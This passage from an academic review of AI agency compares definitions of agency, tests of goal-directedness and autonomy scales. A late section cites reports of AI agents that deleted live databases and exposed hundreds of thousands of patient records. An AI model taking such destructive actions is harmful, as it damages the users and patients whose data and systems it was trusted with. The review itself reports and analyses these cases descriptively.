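| Franklin and Graesser, 1996 | N | N | N | – | – | i | – | – | – | – |
| Floridi and Sanders, 2004 | N | – | N | – | N | i | – | – | – | – |
| List and Pettit, 2011 | N | N | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | N | N | i | N | – | i | – | – | – | – |
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | N | N | N | i | i | i | – | – | – | – |
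| Dung, 2024 | N | N | N | N | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Trafton and colleagues, 2024 | N | N | i | i | i | – | N | N | i | – |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 | N | N | N | i | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Bent, 2025 | N | N | N | i | N | N | – | – | – | – |
| Strict total | 12 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loose total | 13 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Action, goals, autonomy and planning rank first to fourth, in that order, on both counts. Communication is fifth on the strict count, ahead of memory and learning. Both overtake it on the loose count, because authors who include communication tend to name it explicitly, while a reader looking for memory or learning can find them in phrases such as "over time" or "adapt to change".

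All seven AI accounts include the capacity to act, six include goals and five include autonomy. None includes or implies emotion, emotion recognition or responsibility. These three attributes come only from the two measures of perceived agency. Emotion recognition comes mostly from the 2007 survey, because the Perceived Agency scale at most implies it, in the item about treating others as if they had a mind.

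None of the thirteen accounts names responsibility. The closest attribute is morality in the 2007 survey, where the item was about telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. That counts only as implying responsibility, because someone can know right from wrong without being answerable for an outcome, as when a passenger sees that the driver is going too fast. For List and Pettit, the ability to judge right and wrong is one of three conditions of responsibility, and control over the choice is another.

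The 2007 list is also the only one that does not name the capacity to act. Its items imply it, since working towards a goal and trying to do the right thing both involve doing something, but respondents never compared the characters on their ability to act. Gray and colleagues were not trying to define agency, which makes this omission less surprising.

Some entries could reasonably be different. Russell and Norvig's definition contains only perceiving and acting. Every "implied" entry in their row depends on Bent, who credits their 1995 textbook with a longer list: operating autonomously, perceiving, persisting over a prolonged period, adapting to change, and creating and pursuing goals. Without that list, the loose totals fall to 11 for goals, 10 for autonomy, 6 for memory and 4 for learning, but the order stays the same. Counting Franklin and Graesser's optional properties as implied adds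 one each to learning, communication and emotion, and also leaves the order unchanged.

Autonomy is harder to classify. The 2007 survey has an item on self-control, but it covers restraining one's own desires, emotions and impulses, which a person without much autonomy, such as a prisoner, can also do. Chan and colleagues get an "i" for implying autonomy because they say that it corresponds most closely to directness of impact, which is on their list, and overlaps with their other characteristics. The "i" does not mean that they think autonomy is enough for agency. They say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because these robots work within strict confines and affect only the product they are making.

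The choice of columns matters at least as much as these decisions. Perception has no column, although Russell and Norvig, Wooldridge and Jennings, Franklin and Graesser, List and Pettit, and Bent all require an agent to perceive or represent its surroundings. With at least five accounts, perception would rank above planning on the strict count. Someone who started from the AI lists would have included perception, and might not have thought of a column for emotion recognition.

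### When "over time" becomes memory

Memory rises from 2 accounts to 7 when the count is loose, the largest increase for any attribute. Most of the increase comes from counting persistence as memory. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to be "temporally continuous", by which they mean a process that keeps running. They accept that a thermostat meets all their conditions. A simple thermostat can run all winter without memory, because it responds only to the present temperature.

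Memory can also exist without this kind of persistence. Franklin and Graesser's standard example of a program that is not an agent is a payroll program, which runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. Such a program might well keep a record of what each employee has earned since January and use it every month. It would still fail their test, because it does not keep running between uses and its output does not normally affect what it senses next.

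The five accounts that imply memory or persistence vary in how strongly they imply it. Floridi and Sanders require learning from past interactions, which is impossible without retaining some effect of them. Chan and colleagues describe long-term planning as making decisions that depend on one another over time, which also suggests that something carries over between them. Franklin and Graesser, Shavit and colleagues, and the longer list that Bent attributes to Russell and Norvig mention only duration. If duration alone does not count, memory's loose total is 4, behind learning instead of ahead of it.

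Bent's third requirement is much closer to memory. A system must maintain and update some representation of its environment that persists between interactions. A model that handles each input separately and keeps no context does not qualify. A thermostat that stores nothing would also fail, so "temporally continuous" and "state awareness" can't be the same attribute.

Learning presents a similar problem. Franklin and Graesser use "adaptive" as another name for learning, which they define as changing behaviour because of previous experience. But people also call something adaptable when it copes with a variety of conditions, as a car with four-wheel drive can cope with mud without learning. The Perceived Agency scale's item on adapting to different situations and Shavit and colleagues' adaptability dimension therefore count only as implying learning.

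### What larger reviews have counted

Researchers have reviewed much larger samples, though mostly to answer other questions. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed papers on human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. In May 2022 they searched one conference series and five journals for papers with "agency" or "autonomy" in the abstract or keywords. They found 207 and kept the 161 that discussed human agency or autonomy, which dated from 1990 to 2022.

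Only 58 of these papers defined either term explicitly. Another 47 conveyed a meaning through related statements, and in 55 the meaning was less clear or inconsistent. A paper on a two-player game, for instance, treated agency as making decisions rather than just carrying them out, but then reported that the players who gave the orders wanted more agency, meaning a share in shooting the monsters.

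Bennett and colleagues also classified each paper by the aspects of agency it dealt with, and a paper could fall into several categories. Carrying out an activity oneself appeared in 122 papers and making decisions in 99. Fewer dealt with whether outcomes fitted the person's values and goals (41) or how technology shapes a person's identity and values (24). Acting is therefore the most common attribute here too. But all of these papers concern people, such as older adults who want to go on living independently, so the figures don't show what the field expects of a machine.

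Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) also reviewed human agency, among people who interact with robots, and excluded studies of the robot's own agency or autonomy. They searched five databases and recorded 728 articles, or 530 after removing duplicates within each phase of the search. They narrowed these to 201 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 22 by reading the full texts.

The 22 studies fell into two largely separate groups. Those on autonomy used questionnaires or interviews, and mostly defined it as a basic psychological need to act willingly and in line with one's own values. Those on the sense of agency mostly relied on intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the interval between one's own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Four of the 22 defined neither concept. Glawe and colleagues identified perceived control as common to both groups, but found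 no study that brought the two together.

*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviews research on writing, drawing and designing with AI, and considers both people and machines. A search for terms such as "co-writing" together with "agency" returned 2,799 records. Restricting these to relevant venues and the past 20 years left 728, and screening left 134 papers. Zhang and colleagues classified how much initiative the AI takes, from a passive tool to a cooperative partner, and how users control it. They treat a machine's agency as the capacity to think and act that people perceive in it, so much of their evidence concerns perceived agency.

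Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, give figures about machines, but only for the phrases "social agency" and "social agent". They found one or both in at least 45 papers from a single robotics conference between 2011 and 2020. Many of these papers never defined the phrase, and usage varied between them. This supports Bennett and colleagues' finding that people often write about agency without explaining what they mean, but it does not show which attributes the writers would have included in a definition.

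Two smaller comparisons are closer to the count of thirteen, because they compare definitions of machine agents. Franklin and Graesser discussed ten definitions from the early and mid-1990s before offering their own. Six of the ten name autonomy and three require communication. According to one of those three, software agents are programs that engage in dialogue, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information. Franklin and Graesser remarked that this definition had almost nothing in common with the seven before it. A few more definitions from the same group of researchers would have moved communication well up the table.

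Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions from AI research, three of which are also in the sample of thirteen, and concluded that autonomy is a key property of all seven. They counted loosely, since only four of the definitions as quoted use the word "autonomous". For example, they treat Russell and Norvig's "acting" as autonomous action. Memory is explicit in only one of the seven, a 2023 description of simulated characters who "remember and reflect on days past".

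### Why a frequent attribute need not be a defining one

An attribute can appear on nearly every list and still do little to distinguish agents from other things. The capacity to act has the highest total, and Russell and Norvig's definition contains little else. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, then every program senses and acts, which makes every program an agent by that definition. They wanted to exclude a payroll program, and did so by adding less common conditions such as temporal continuity.

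The lists are not independent either. Bent derived the three minimum requirements from themes that recur in Russell and Norvig, Shavit and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues, all of whom are in the sample, so counting Bent as the tenth account to include goals partly counts the same support twice. Jackson and Williams built their theory of social agency on interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, the three criteria that Floridi and Sanders had proposed. Including both Jackson and Williams's theory and Wissuchek and Zschech's four conditions in the sample would have doubled the strict total for learning from 2 to 4 without adding a new reason to think that agents must learn.

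An attribute's popularity can also reflect what the authors were working on. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition they reviewed "grew directly out of the set of examples" its author had in mind. Someone who builds programs that negotiate with each other will naturally think of communication. Chan and colleagues emphasised reaching goals without detailed instructions because they wanted to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that an attribute may appear on most lists partly because certain kinds of project were common.

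The totals also combine different kinds of claim. Of the seven accounts that name autonomy, only three (Wooldridge and Jennings, Franklin and Graesser, and Floridi and Sanders) make it a condition of being an agent, and the other four treat it as a matter of degree. The 2007 survey found only that memory tends to accompany perceived agency. Russell and Norvig called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts the world into agents and everything else.

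An attribute may be listed rarely because most authors take it for granted. Only Bent and the 2007 survey list memory, but an AI system that books a flight and then a hotel for the same dates has to keep track of those dates. Authors who list long-term planning may have thought the need for memory too obvious to mention.

The number of accounts that list an attribute can't settle whether agency requires it, because that depends on cases. Ten of the thirteen accounts include goals, but Floridi and Sanders leave them out. A counterexample to their account would be something that interacts, runs by itself and learns, but is clearly not an agent because it has no goals. Their account would gain support from something that does all three without goals and is clearly an agent.

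## The capacity to act and to pursue goals

A carpenter who planes a door acts in the sense used in most accounts of agency, whereas acid acts on metal only in the loose sense of changing it. One requirement for agency is that the change come from the agent itself. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, contrast a bird flapping its wings, which is the source of its own movement, with a wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it. Acid also meets this requirement, since it is the source of the damage to the metal, so accounts of agency usually require a goal as well. The carpenter planes the door so that it will close, takes more off where it sticks, and stops once it fits. The acid does nothing comparable. Researchers disagree about how little it takes to have a goal.

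### From a stone to a language model with tools

A falling stone can dent a car, but Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) argue in *Agents and Devices* that a desire to reach the ground would not explain the shape of its path. Many paths lead to the ground, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola the stone actually follows. A stone that lands on a ledge also does nothing to get past it.

A thermostat corrects for obstacles. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room returns to the set temperature. Orseau and colleagues follow Daniel Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, because two equally simple descriptions fit it, a rule (start heating when the temperature is too low) and a goal (keep the temperature close to the setting). The thermostat's options are very limited, however. *Agency from a causal perspective* notes that it can choose only the heater's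 output.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, counts a bacterium that moves away from harmful substances as pursuing a goal in a minimal sense, since it reliably avoids what would damage it. Biologists who tie agency to self-maintenance count the bacterium as an agent but not a thermostat, which does nothing to keep itself in existence. Someone who only asks whether a system reaches the same state despite disturbances has less reason to exclude the thermostat.

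A chess engine is clearly better described in terms of goals. An opponent who knows nothing about its code can still expect it to take an undefended queen. Orseau and colleagues give a similar example from Go. The program AlphaGo includes a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of what it does.

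A language model that only returns text can draft an email, but a person has to send it. Dung holds that such a model lacks even minimal efficacy, the ability to change the world without someone else carrying out the change. It may still be an agent. A general who dictates orders from a hospital bed has acted, although other people move the troops. Dung likewise counts people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, as agents, but with less agency because they lack efficacy. Text can also have large effects through its readers. *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it talks only to its developers or to millions of users.

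If the same model has an email tool, it can send the message itself. If the message bounces, it can look up another address and try again. The tool adds efficacy. Reading the result lets the model correct for obstacles, as the thermostat does, but with far more options. Whether the model has a goal depends on what having a goal requires.

### Dennett's test and what it lets in

Dennett holds that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to predict what it does. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It treats the system as if it were a rational agent that chooses actions based on its beliefs and desires. The physical stance instead predicts behaviour from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett's test for having a goal does not require any particular inner state, so it can apply to bacteria, people and software.

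A definition of agency based on having goals may include too many things. Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so. The problem also has a mathematical version. If a system values every outcome at zero, every action is as good as any other, so whatever the system does is the best it could do. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out that a system has this empty goal.

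Defenders of the test can reply that a goal must help predict the behaviour, not merely be consistent with it. Someone who already expects the rock to roll downhill can't predict its movement any better by supposing that it wants to. This reply deals with the rock and the broken thermostat, but a pocket calculator is a harder case. Dung says that attributing the goal of correct calculation to it adds no predictive value, because there is no state that it continuously seeks out or maintains. Yet anyone who assumes that the calculator will give the right answer can predict what it will show for 7 × 8 without knowing how its circuits work. The calculator seems to pass the predictive test and to fail only the further requirement that a system aim for some state in many situations and keep to it despite disturbance.

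Dung also says that the best way to predict the behavior of a sufficiently complex language model, before further training, is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But if the calculator has no goal because it maintains no state, it is hard to see what state such a model maintains.

Attributing goals is also more useful to some observers than to others. An engineer with a wiring diagram may not need to attribute goals to a machine that everyone else can understand only by doing so. Dung replies that the goals do not exist only relative to an interpreter, because the patterns in the behaviour are objective even if someone has to take the intentional stance to notice them.

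### Habitual and goal-directed control

Two systems can behave identically and still choose their actions differently. In habitual control, a system learns how good each action is in each situation, without storing what the action leads to. In goal-directed control, it stores what each action leads to and how valuable each outcome is, and uses both to work out the value of each action. The difference shows in the systems' behavior when the value of an outcome changes.

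Suppose two mice have often run through a maze with cheese on the left, worth 10 to them, and seeds on the right, worth 2. The habitual mouse has learned "left is worth 10, right is worth 2". The goal-directed mouse has learned "left leads to cheese, right leads to seeds" and separately values cheese at 10 and seeds at 2. Both go left. Then each mouse eats some of the same cheese outside the maze and becomes ill, so the cheese is now worth 0 to them.

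When the goal-directed mouse returns to the maze, it still predicts cheese on the left, but this now gives left a value of 0, so it goes right. The habitual mouse has had no new experience of turning left, and its stored value is still 10. It has to go left and be disappointed before that value falls. If each visit closes half the gap between the stored value and what the mouse actually gets, the next four runs look like this:

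| Run after the illness | Habitual mouse: value of left | Habitual mouse goes | Goal-directed mouse: value of left | Goal-directed mouse goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Left | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 5 | Left | 0 | Right |
| 3 | 2.5 | Left | 0 | Right |
| 4 | 1.25 | Right | 0 | Right |

The value of going right is 2 throughout. The goal-directed mouse has an advantage here only because it still predicts correctly where the cheese is. If someone had secretly swapped the cheese and the seeds, it would have gone to the wrong side too.

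For Dung, habitual control still expresses preferences, so the first mouse has goals in the minimal sense, but a high level of goal-directedness requires the second mouse's kind of control. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that artificial systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something reasonably called acting for reasons. This view clearly resembles Davidson's account, on which a reason combines a favourable attitude with a belief about the action. The second mouse's valuation of seeds and its prediction that going right leads to them roughly play these two roles. Dung thinks this makes acting for reasons too easy. People's brains also calculate the outcomes of movements in ways they can neither experience nor reflect on, and philosophers do not usually call the results reasons.

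Liljeholm (2021) makes a different criticism, that theories of goal-directed behaviour confuse reward with contingency, meaning how outcomes depend on actions. Liljeholm proposes measuring agency by instrumental divergence, which is how much the available actions differ in the outcomes they produce. If both sides of the maze led to equally good cheese, the mouse would be rewarded whichever way it went, but its choice would make no difference. Instrumental divergence measures how much control a situation offers, which could be very little even for a mouse with goals.

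### Butlin's case for a basic kind of agency

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that even a habitual learner can be an agent, as long as it has learned to do things for the sake of what they make possible later. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. For example, when a bird learns to peck at red pellets, some state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. Because of that correlation, pecking in that state is rewarded and becomes a habit. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action. The theory requires the connection between state and behaviour to be learned, so it excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

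Butlin objects that the theory includes AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its developers showed it labelled pictures and adjusted it after each one to make the correct label more likely. It developed internal patterns that tend to occur when a picture shows a panda, and it learned to answer "panda" in response to those patterns because they indicate pandas. That satisfies Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything. According to Butlin, it lacks any influence over what it sees next, since the next picture is the same whether it answers "panda" or "teapot".

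Butlin contrasts it with a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to numerical rewards. The program saw the screen and the changes in its score. Many useful moves score nothing at the time, so it had to learn their value indirectly. It used a method called Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect after taking an action in a given state. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

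reward + discount × value of the best next action − old estimate.

The discount reduces the weight of later rewards. Imagine a robot that must press a button to open a door, which earns nothing, and then go through the door, which earns 10. It estimates the value of each action, starting at 0. There is no discount, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards the action's reward plus the value of the best next action. On the first run, the value of pressing the button stays at 0, because going through the door has no value yet. The value of going through the door then rises to 5. On the second run, pressing the button leads to an action worth 5, so its own value rises to 2.5. The robot has learned to value pressing the button because of the reward that follows.

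Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On the proposed definition, a system is an agent if and only if learning has shaped how some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and that learning is sensitive to instrumental value. A robot programmed to follow the best route through a maze does not qualify, because it has learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best also does not qualify, because pulling one lever does not change the choice it faces next.

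The definition makes agency depend on a system's history. Developers often stop a game-playing program from learning once it is good enough. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because its moves result from the right kind of learning. If the developers then trained a second program to copy the first one's moves, as AlexNet learned to copy labels, the copy might play identically, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent. The original learned its moves because they helped it win later points, whereas the copy learned them because they were in its training data. This is a real difference in how the two programs came to behave as they do, but it need not matter to someone playing against them.

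By the same reasoning, Butlin argued in 2022 that language models such as GPT-3 were not agents. In their basic training they predicted the next word of existing texts, so their predictions never changed what came next. When they were in use, each word they produced became part of their input, but they had not learned to exploit this.

That verdict does not apply to every later language model. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning to give responses that people rated highly. If each word counts as a separate output, the early words of a response affect both the later ones and the final rating, so the training seems to be sensitive to instrumental value. The case is closer to the slot machines if the whole response counts as one output. A model that learns by reinforcement to fix software over many steps is a clearer case. It would meet Butlin's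 conditions, because opening a file brings no reward by itself but lets the model find the fault.

### Two formal tests

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A "device", in their terms, is something that an observer describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is something that the observer describes by what it is trying to achieve. The observer considers many possible rules and many possible goals, and works out how probable each group makes the observed behaviour. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

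P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible rules chose each step from the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Their published likelihoods imply the following odds:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
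|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule would have reached it. The random case shows a limitation of the method, which can choose between only two explanations, neither of which fitted well.

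In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds were about a trillion to one in favour of the device explanation if the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, but about 700 trillion to one in favour of the agent explanation if the observer allowed agents to change their minds. The same behaviour can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on what the observer assumes about agents.

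*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two other problems. When a system has only a couple of possible behaviours, any rule describing what it does is already so short that a goal can't give a simpler description. The test also uses only what a system actually does, so it may count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe and stop the water.

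Their alternative is to change the world and see whether the behaviour changes. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it heads left. Suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten instead. If the mouse learns of this and starts heading left, the cheese's location was part of the reason it went right before. Making the ice reverse the mouse's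 direction three times out of four should have the same effect.

The method can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, a game-playing program usually fails once its developers stop it from learning, but the training process that produced it passes. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from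 the process that creates them. The same is presumably true of a bacterium whose responses are entirely inherited, with evolution as the process.

Butlin and Kenton's team therefore both consider a program's origins, but Butlin counts the finished program as an agent and Kenton's team generally does not. Kenton's test is more informative for predicting what a program will do in unfamiliar conditions, because it directly measures whether the program will adjust. An experimenter could apply it to a language model that has tools by telling the model that the "save" command now deletes files. If the model uses another command to keep the file, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do, even though it no longer learns by changing its internal settings.

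The proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that they respond in the best possible way to every change they know about, but people and mice do not. The method also treats a person and a robot with exactly the same goal as a single agent.

### Frames of reference and internal structure

Abel and colleagues think that any test for agency depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' minimal agency into four conditions (having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to reach it) and argue that each depends on a frame of reference. For a person feeling their way with a stick, the boundary could be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Whether a system counts as the source of an action depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge.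 If observers recorded where the mouse went but left out the cheese, Kenton and colleagues' method would label the mouse's position itself as the goal.

Adaptation has the same problem. A program that always makes the same move in the same position adapts in the sense that its moves change as the game changes, but not in the sense of changing its rule for choosing moves.

The argument is philosophical and has no formal proof, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They call the choice arbitrary, which seems too strong. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of taste. Once the frame is fixed, there is a correct answer, and some frames are more useful than others for a given purpose. Someone repairing a thermostat has good reason to draw its boundary around the box on the wall, while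 including the heater makes sense for studying why houses stay warm.

The proposal in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* rejects frame-dependence, on the grounds that it would make agency a property of perspective and not of the system. It also rejects judging by behaviour alone. The best poker player at the table can lose to bad cards, and two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. The proposal is to examine how a system processes information, and it distinguishes three classes:

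- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states that carry over from earlier inputs, but a fixed rule for processing information.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents on this view, though not all of them are. The proposal's supporting simulations compared a thermostatic switch, an electronic component whose resistance depends on its past inputs (a memristor), and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. Given a regularly repeating signal, the switch responded instantly in one of two fixed ways. The ordinary memristor's response depended on earlier inputs but settled into the same loop each time, while the self-adjusting memristor's loop kept shifting. A single electronic component can therefore be a Class III system, so belonging to that class is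 far from sufficient for agency.

Looking inside a system may not avoid the need for a frame, however. The adjustable memristor changes its sensitivity according to fixed equations. If its sensitivity counts as part of its rule, the rule changes and the memristor is in Class III. If its sensitivity counts as another internal state, the rule is fixed and the memristor is in Class II. Abel and colleagues identified the same choice for adaptation. The proposal also lists thermostats under both Class I and Class II, depending on how one models them.

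The condition also conflicts with Butlin's view. A game-playing program that has stopped learning applies a fixed rule, so it is at most in Class II and can't be an agent, but Butlin still counts it as one. The proposal does not classify language models. Their internal settings normally stay fixed during use, but what they have already written affects how they handle the next input. This could again be interpreted as either a change of rule or only a change of state.

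### How far AI agents now act on the world

None of these tests measures how much a system can do, and even a simple script can do a great deal if it has access to a bank account. The best evidence of what current AI agents can do comes from their tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which directly change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

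Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total usage over the 16 months. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which were available for 42,498 of the tools. However, a tool downloaded once may never be used or may run thousands of times, and the data exclude companies' private tools. The figures are therefore better evidence that developers increasingly want agents to act than of how many actions agents carry out.

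Most of this activity is software development and other IT work, which accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. The growth in action tools came largely from general-purpose ones, which let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. An agent that can click and type anywhere in a browser can book a flight, post a comment or fill in a tax form without a separate tool for each, so this growth matters more than the number of tools might suggest.

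Most action tools support tasks with moderate stakes, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing quickly. Agents have already made serious mistakes. Stein cites cases in which they deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. An agent that could only give advice would have needed a person to carry out those actions.

AI systems also increasingly help make the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the new tool packages published in January 2025 and in 62% of those from February 2026. Usually this means a programmer worked with a coding agent, not that an agent decided what to build. But a coding agent that can write a tool and then use it is no longer limited to the actions its developers provided.

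## Autonomy

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define autonomy as an agent's capacity to exercise its other capacities, such as planning and learning, more or less without outside control. On this definition, a system can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tools has some independence in how it works, but it usually writes them to finish a job that somebody gave it. Whether it counts as autonomous depends on which kind of independence is meant, and writers have used "autonomy" for at least five different things.

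### Five kinds of independence

Autonomy can mean starting to act without a prompt or running without supervision. An email assistant might detect that its user has two meetings at the same time and draft an apology to one of the organisers unprompted. If it can't send the message until the user approves it, it still runs under supervision. Coding agents, by contrast, usually wait for an instruction and may then work alone for an hour.

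A system can run without supervision even when its designers have determined everything it does. A washing machine, for example, completes its cycle by following a fixed program. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about single-celled organisms. They regulate themselves, but how they react to light seems to depend on what kind of organism they are, not on anything the individual has learned.

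Russell and Norvig hold that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own experience, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) uses the same test. AlphaZero does well on this test because it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton report that it improved as its developers removed human input. But it did not decide to play chess, or to play to win. Language models are harder to classify because their designers did not program their knowledge into them, but the models learned most of it from other people's writing instead of their own experience.

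Setting one's own goals is a further kind of independence. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, treats the source of a system's goals and tasks as central to its autonomy. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a borderline case, an AI agent that starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. In one overnight session nobody gave it a task, so it chose its own. It did not choose the purposes its tasks served, because it picked from built-in routines for inspecting the computer and improving itself. Its developers' policy also ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

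In the tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant, autonomy means governing oneself by reasons. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) describes an autonomous being as one that forms its own rules of action by some kind of rational process. A program that picked a new goal at random every morning would set its own goals in a thin sense, but it would not be autonomous in the Kantian sense because it would have no reason for any of them. Kantian autonomy requires little other independence. A call-centre clerk who can't depart from her script can still have it, because she reads the script for a reason.

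### What the graded scales measure

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which defines six levels of driving automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted it to AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. In the table, "principal" means whoever directs the agent.

| Level | Cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | The system can act only as its principal dictates |
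| 1 | One automated system assists the driver | The system does one task by itself, and the principal directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | Several automated functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged | The system does a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | The car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over | The system does most tasks by itself but needs the principal's input on critical decisions |
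| 4 | The car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver need not intervene | The system does every task by itself in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others |
| 5 | The car does all the driving in all conditions | The system does every task without oversight or control |

Both scales measure how much someone else still has to do or watch. They leave out how the system acquired its abilities, so a car that follows hand-written rules and a car that learned to drive could both be at level 5. They also leave out where the system's goals come from. The passenger chooses a driverless taxi's destination, but as Chai and Railton point out, the taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and it has no time to consult anyone before avoiding a crash.

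Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put goals on a scale of goal complexity, separate from autonomy. A system at the top of that scale can generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague instructions. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* instead counts the source of goals as part of autonomy. A system that ran a warehouse alone for a year, on targets its owner had set, could therefore be fully autonomous according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel but not according to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*.

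The levels are harder to apply to AI agents than to cars because driving involves a fairly definite list of tasks, while an AI agent has no such list. Its level therefore depends on which tasks the assessor includes. A thermostat, for example, does its one task without oversight, so it could be placed at level 1 because it does a single task, or at level 5 because it does every task it has. The principal also need not be human. A coding agent that takes step-by-step instructions from another AI system has little autonomy on this scale, even if no person is watching either of them.

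Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider level 5 undesirable because the principal loses control. They make an exception for systems that have limited capabilities, are robustly aligned with what people want, and can't affect much outside a contained environment.

Robotics researchers often start from Beer and colleagues' definition of autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan, and act to reach a goal without external control. The goal may be the robot's own or one that somebody gave it. *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) turns this definition into a questionnaire, the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale. It has three items on each of five components: sensing, planning, acting, having a goal, and freedom from control. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 7.

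Sousa Silva and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 76 people who played a game with a remote robot that collected resources for them. The robot's average autonomy rating was 4.10 in the version where it asked which of three resources to collect next, 4.43 where it chose one and asked for a yes or no, and 4.86 where it only announced its choice. The robot did not need the answers to its questions, so these differences came from how it talked and not from what it could do. A robot that checks with its colleagues may therefore look less autonomous than an equally capable one that does not.

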